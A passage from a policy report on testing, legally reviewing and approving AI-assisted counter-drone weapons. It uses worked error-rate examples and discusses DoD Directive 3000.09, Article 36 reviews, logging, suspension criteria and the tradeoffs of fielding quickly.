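| 5% | 50% | 2.5 |
| 40% | 2% | 0.8 |
| 40% | 50% | 20 |

Small samples add more uncertainty. If the 2% came from one wrong approval in 50 suitable tracks, the true rate could be as high as 9%, at 95% confidence. That alone would raise the expected number of wrong approvals from 0.1 to nearly 0.5 a year. Collecting 50 such tracks from the site's own traffic would take ten years, so testers have to plant them or use recordings from similar sites.

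The commander also needs the same calculation for attackers. If recognition passes 95% of hostile drones, identification passes 90% of those, and the operator approves 90% of the drones that pass both checks, the crew fires at only 77% of attackers. An extra check that halves wrongful engagements may not be worth adding if it also blocks many justified shots.

### What the approval should cover

An approval for "the counter-drone system" is too broad, because the test results apply only to particular equipment used in a particular way. For the depot, an approval might read like this:

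| Item | Invented entry for the depot |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Named radar, camera and interceptor, with the software and model versions tested |
| Place | The depot only, within the surveyed firing arc |
| Targets | Uncrewed aircraft under 55 pounds |
| Mode | An officer approves each shot; automatic interception stays locked |
| Conditions | Visibility above 2 km, and no more than six tracks per officer |
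| Expected errors | Wrongful engagements a year and attacks missed, each with its 95% upper limit |
| Expiry | 12 months, or sooner after any listed change |

An independent evaluator should sign for the evidence, and a legal adviser should sign for the authority to use force. The commander who would answer for a wrongful engagement should sign to accept the remaining risk. The supplier should not sign for any of these, although its data can support the evaluator's findings.

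A senior official who approves the same system for many sites should consider the total number of wrongful engagements expected across all of them. At 0.1 a year per site, 30 sites would have three a year in total.

### DoD Directive 3000.09

The main American policy on weapons that can choose their own targets is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, which took effect on 25 January 2023. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. The deadline passed in early September, but no replacement appears to be public. An evaluator should check the Department's directives website before relying on the 2023 text.

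The directive requires rigorous checks of hardware and software, and realistic tests against opponents who adapt. The tests must provide "sufficient confidence" that the system works as expected and keeps each engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If the system can't stay within those limits, it must stop or get the operator's input before continuing. The directive gives no acceptable error rate, so an evaluator still has to agree on one with the commander.

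Three senior Pentagon officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Many counter-drone systems escape this senior review through one of two exemptions:

- **Semi-autonomous weapons.** The exemption applies only if the system has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. A site that merely switches off an automatic mode probably cannot rely on it.
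- **Supervised defence of fixed sites.** An operator-supervised weapon may select and engage equipment, as opposed to people, to stop time-critical or saturation attacks on an installation with personnel. The weapon does not have to be at the installation itself.

Automatic interception of fast drones at the depot would fit the second exemption quite well if an operator supervises it. The case is weaker for a lone hobby drone when the officer has three minutes to decide, and an unstaffed fuel store would not seem to qualify. A commander who wants to use an exempt system in another way needs specific approval.

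An exemption removes only the senior review. The testing duties and legal review still apply, and the military service must still certify that operators have had suitable training. Officials should also document why the system is exempt, before development and again before fielding, and an evaluator can ask for that document. Outsiders usually cannot see such decisions, and Human Rights Watch (2023) has urged the Pentagon to make its reviews transparent and limit its use of waivers.

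### Legal review and the Geneva talks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a member state to review any new weapon it studies, develops, acquires or adopts. The state must determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. The article does not specify a method or require the state to publish the result.

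The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its policy requires similar reviews. Under Directive 3000.09, these reviews cover modifications as well as new purchases and must address both domestic and international law.

A lawyer reviewing a counter-drone weapon needs the test results, because the law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians. A review based on the supplier's overall accuracy figure could miss a high error rate for light aircraft. A favourable review means only that the weapon can be used lawfully, so the crew still has to judge whether each shot is lawful.

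American lawyers now have less time to review counter-drone weapons. A memorandum that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 calls for them to do so within about ten days of receiving the necessary information, according to Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That may be enough if the evidence is complete, so the evaluator should have the error rates, including those for harmless aircraft, ready before the ten days begin.

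International rules specific to autonomous weapons are still years away. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that on 21 November 2026, countries meeting in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. Nearly 100 countries had pushed for binding rules, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and the convention works by consensus. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) says countries may still propose binding or optional rules.

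The agreement therefore adds no requirement for a system awaiting approval in 2026, but it could still affect one that a site expects to use for ten years. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban the use of autonomous weapons against people and restrict other uses to military objectives. A weapon that fires only at uncrewed attack drones should fit such rules more easily than one that can also fire at crewed aircraft.

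### Authority to act in the United States

Inside the United States, a crew needs legal authority to shoot down a drone, even if its weapon is lawful and has been tested. For the military, the main statute granting that authority is section 130i of Title 10 of the US Code. It applies only to the protection of "covered" facilities and assets, so the evaluator has to confirm that the site is one of them.

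Hegseth issued new guidance on using these powers on 8 December 2025. It consolidated about ten older memoranda and gave commanders discretion to defend military airspace, according to the Department of War's fact sheet *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*. Joint Interagency Task Force 401's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery* (2026) cites an inspector general's finding that the older "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left critical installations exposed to drones.

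Other agencies depend on different laws, which can expire. The counter-drone powers of the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security lapsed on 30 September 2025, Commercial UAV News reports, although federal agencies were stopping drones again by the 2026 World Cup. An approval should therefore name the law it relies on and end if that law expires. It should also confirm any arrangements with the FAA.

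A site may have clear legal powers but lack detailed rules for using them. Commercial UAV News argues that federal agencies have not developed comprehensive domestic rules of engagement for drones, and recommends combining military rules with police standards on necessary and proportionate force. Until such rules exist, the depot's commander and lawyers would have to write their own and test the crew on them.

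### What the marketplace certifies

JIATF 401's marketplace is an online catalogue from which authorized agencies can order counter-drone equipment under an existing contract. The task force has vetted the products through its own testing programme, and the catalogue will link to data on how they perform against different classes of drone and in different surroundings, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *JIATF Brings Counter-UAS Marketplace to Initial Operational Capability*. The article calls the catalogue a de facto "approved list".

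A marketplace listing is useful evidence that a product performed acceptably in the task force's tests, and the data should help the depot reject unsuitable products early. But the public accounts do not include the score a product needs to be listed. A listing also cannot show that a radar and an interceptor from different companies work together at the depot, that the guards can operate them, or that the site has legal authority to fire. Similarly, Hegseth said in his September memorandum that buying or testing a system does not count as success until operators can use it lawfully and safely.

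*JIATF-401 Marketplace strengthens allies' defense against drone threats* (Scher, 2026) reports that Romania gained access to the marketplace in April 2026. As a party to Additional Protocol I, Romania must still conduct its own Article 36 review of any new weapon it buys there.

Independent auditors may not report soon on how well the military services follow the task force's policy on testing, buying and using these systems. The Pentagon's inspector general announced an evaluation of this in April 2026, but in June the office changed the subject to whether the systems can work together (DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Interoperability of DoW Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026)).

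### Changes that require new tests

The September memorandum lets the military services repeat a counter-drone weapon's safety review for the same setup and purpose only after a "material change" that adds a new risk, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. This avoids needless reviews, but a supplier may describe a material change as minor. The site should list the changes that count as material before it approves the system.

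| Change | What it can affect | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New software | Timing, track matching, displays and interlocks | Replay of recorded traffic, a dry run and a check of every interlock input |
| Retrained model | Which harmless objects pass recognition | Unseen recordings, then identification and operator tests on the new errors |
| New type of drone, hostile or friendly | Recognition, identification and the time available | Flights or recordings of that type |
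| New site | Number and mix of tracks, background, firing arcs and legal powers | Local recordings, a dry run and the full error calculation |
| New crew | Approval rate and handovers | Individual tests and a full simulated watch |

A retrained model can make the whole system worse even if the model itself has improved. In the invented example, the old model wrongly passed 100 harmless tracks a year. Suppose the new one wrongly passes only 60, but 25 of them are of a kind the old model rejected. The identification step still wrongly passes 5% of the other 35, but it passes 40% of the 25 new ones. About 12 harmless tracks a year now reach the operator instead of five. Even if the operator still approves only 2% of them, the expected number of wrongful engagements rises from 0.1 to 0.24 a year.

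Testers can catch new errors by running the same recordings through the old and new versions and examining every harmless track that only the new version passes. They should then run those tracks through the later checks and show them to the operators. The site should also forbid a model from learning while it is in use, because otherwise nobody could say which version the tests had covered.

Moving a system to a busier site can increase the risk even if its error rates stay the same. At a site with 100,000 harmless tracks a year, the system would make one wrongful engagement a year instead of one every ten years.

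Some earlier test evidence remains useful after a change. If a net interceptor brought down a certain quadcopter at one base, it will probably do so at another in similar weather. False alarm rates carry over much less reliably. Under the September memorandum, officials are to use test data and approvals from other services when these apply to comparable cases, so the evaluator should state which results carry over and why.

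Under Directive 3000.09, an autonomous weapon that has been through senior review needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that they fall outside the original approval. Smaller changes may still need tests. CSIS argues that the military should treat the software that combines sensor data and selects targets as a weapon system in its own right. On that view, a change to the depot's sensor software would deserve the same scrutiny as a change to its interceptor.

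Pentagon software rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 require teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. The rules also require a person to approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function (MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*). A site can ask for the record with each update.

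### Logs needed to reconstruct a shot

After a wrongful engagement, investigators need to find out which check failed and what the crew knew at the time. A recording that starts at the firing command is too late, because the decisive error may have come minutes earlier. The system should keep recent sensor data continuously and save it automatically when a track reaches the approval stage. The log should include:

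- the original sensor data, with the time and health of each sensor;
- the track's full history, including breaks, labels, confidence scores, and software and model versions;
- IFF queries and replies, and the list of friendly flights as it stood at the time;
- a recording of each operator's screen, and of voice calls;
- the weapons control order, and who approved or refused the shot and when;
- every interlock result, firing command, weapon direction and shot.

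The screen recording is essential because what the screen shows may differ from the data in the computer, as it did with IFF replies aboard Gettysburg. All the clocks also have to agree, or investigators could wrongly conclude that a warning came before the shot.

The system should log refusals and blocked shots too. Without these records, an evaluator cannot calculate how often the operator approves harmless tracks. A copy of the log should go to separate storage, where neither the crew nor the supplier can alter it. The software version that made the decision should be kept with the log so that investigators can run the same data through that version again.

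Testers can check the logs with little effort by giving those from a dry run to someone who was not there and asking that person to reconstruct the decision. If the reconstruction differs from what the testers saw, the logs need to be improved before live use begins.

### When to suspend live use

Any wrongful engagement should stop live fire until investigators know the cause. Live fire should also stop if an interlock fails to block an unsafe shot, the system issues a firing command against a harmless aircraft in a dry run, logging is lost or the site's legal authority ends. But waiting for one of these events would leave many problems undiscovered for years. At an average of 2.5 wrongful engagements a year, there is still about a 29% chance that six months will pass without one.

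The site can get an earlier warning from the tracks that reach the operator. In the invented example, five harmless tracks a year are expected to reach the operator. If they arrive at random, fewer than 1% of months would have three or more. The site could suspend automatic fire after such a month and look for a cause, such as a software fault or a new delivery service flying nearby. This works only if somebody investigates the tracks afterwards, including those that the operator refused.

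A suspension can cover only part of the system. If automatic mode is at fault, the site may be able to keep firing with a person approving each shot. If the crew cannot trust identification at all, it can still use the sensors to decide when to order people into shelter. Anyone on watch should be able to suspend live fire, but only the people who signed the original approval should restore it, after seeing evidence that the fault is gone.

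Pentagon policy may put pressure on those people. In a corrected memorandum dated 5 November 2026, Hegseth told officials to record delays and denials of counter-drone requests as a "risk of inaction" and report them to JIATF 401 (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Recording the danger of delay is reasonable, but the site should record the expected number of wrongful engagements next to it, so that a refusal or suspension doesn't look like the only risky choice.

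### Fielding quickly in war

Delay can kill people. Tower 22, for example, still had no weapon that could shoot down drones when it was attacked. Drones also change quickly, so a system that spends two years in testing may be ready only for the drones that were in use when testing began. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) quotes a task force spokesperson who describes the September policy as "treating administrative delay as risk".

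Some officials want to learn more from use in the field. The leaders of Project Agincourt, a Pentagon programme to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems, wrote in October 2026 that they would use "competitions, exercises and combat performance" to decide which systems to expand (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). Combat provides conditions that test ranges cannot reproduce, including an enemy who is trying to win.

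Wrongful engagements are hard to measure in combat because a crew may never learn what it hit, and harmless aircraft that could have exposed an error may have left the area. Military leaders who favour AI also want to be confident in it before it is used. Admiral Frank Bradley, who heads US Special Operations Command, said people must be confident that AI will "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered" (AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026)).

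Which side is right depends on the site, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a forward base faces one attack a month, each attack that gets through kills one person on average, and another two months of testing would leave the base undefended. The system would stop 77% of attackers, so fielding it two months early would prevent about 1.5 deaths. Suppose also, as a worst case, that every wrongful engagement destroys a helicopter with 15 people aboard. Fielding the system early would then cause an average of 0.25 deaths over the two months if there were 0.1 wrongful engagements a year, and more than six if there were 2.5 a year.

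The right decision therefore depends on whether the operators approve 2% or 50% of the software's mistakes, which the base can find out in less than two months. If its operators refuse to approve any of 59 recorded tracks that the software wrongly classified as hostile, their true approval rate for such mistakes is probably below 5%. The expected loss from fielding the system early would then be at most about 0.6 lives, provided that the other rates hold. At 12 seconds a track, each operator could finish the test in about 12 minutes, although finding suitable recordings would take longer.

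The September memorandum allows interim or time-limited approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. For this base, a sensible interim approval might last 60 days, require an officer to approve every shot, and exclude areas that helicopters use. The remaining tests could continue during that time, and the evaluator could review every logged approval or refusal to fire each week.
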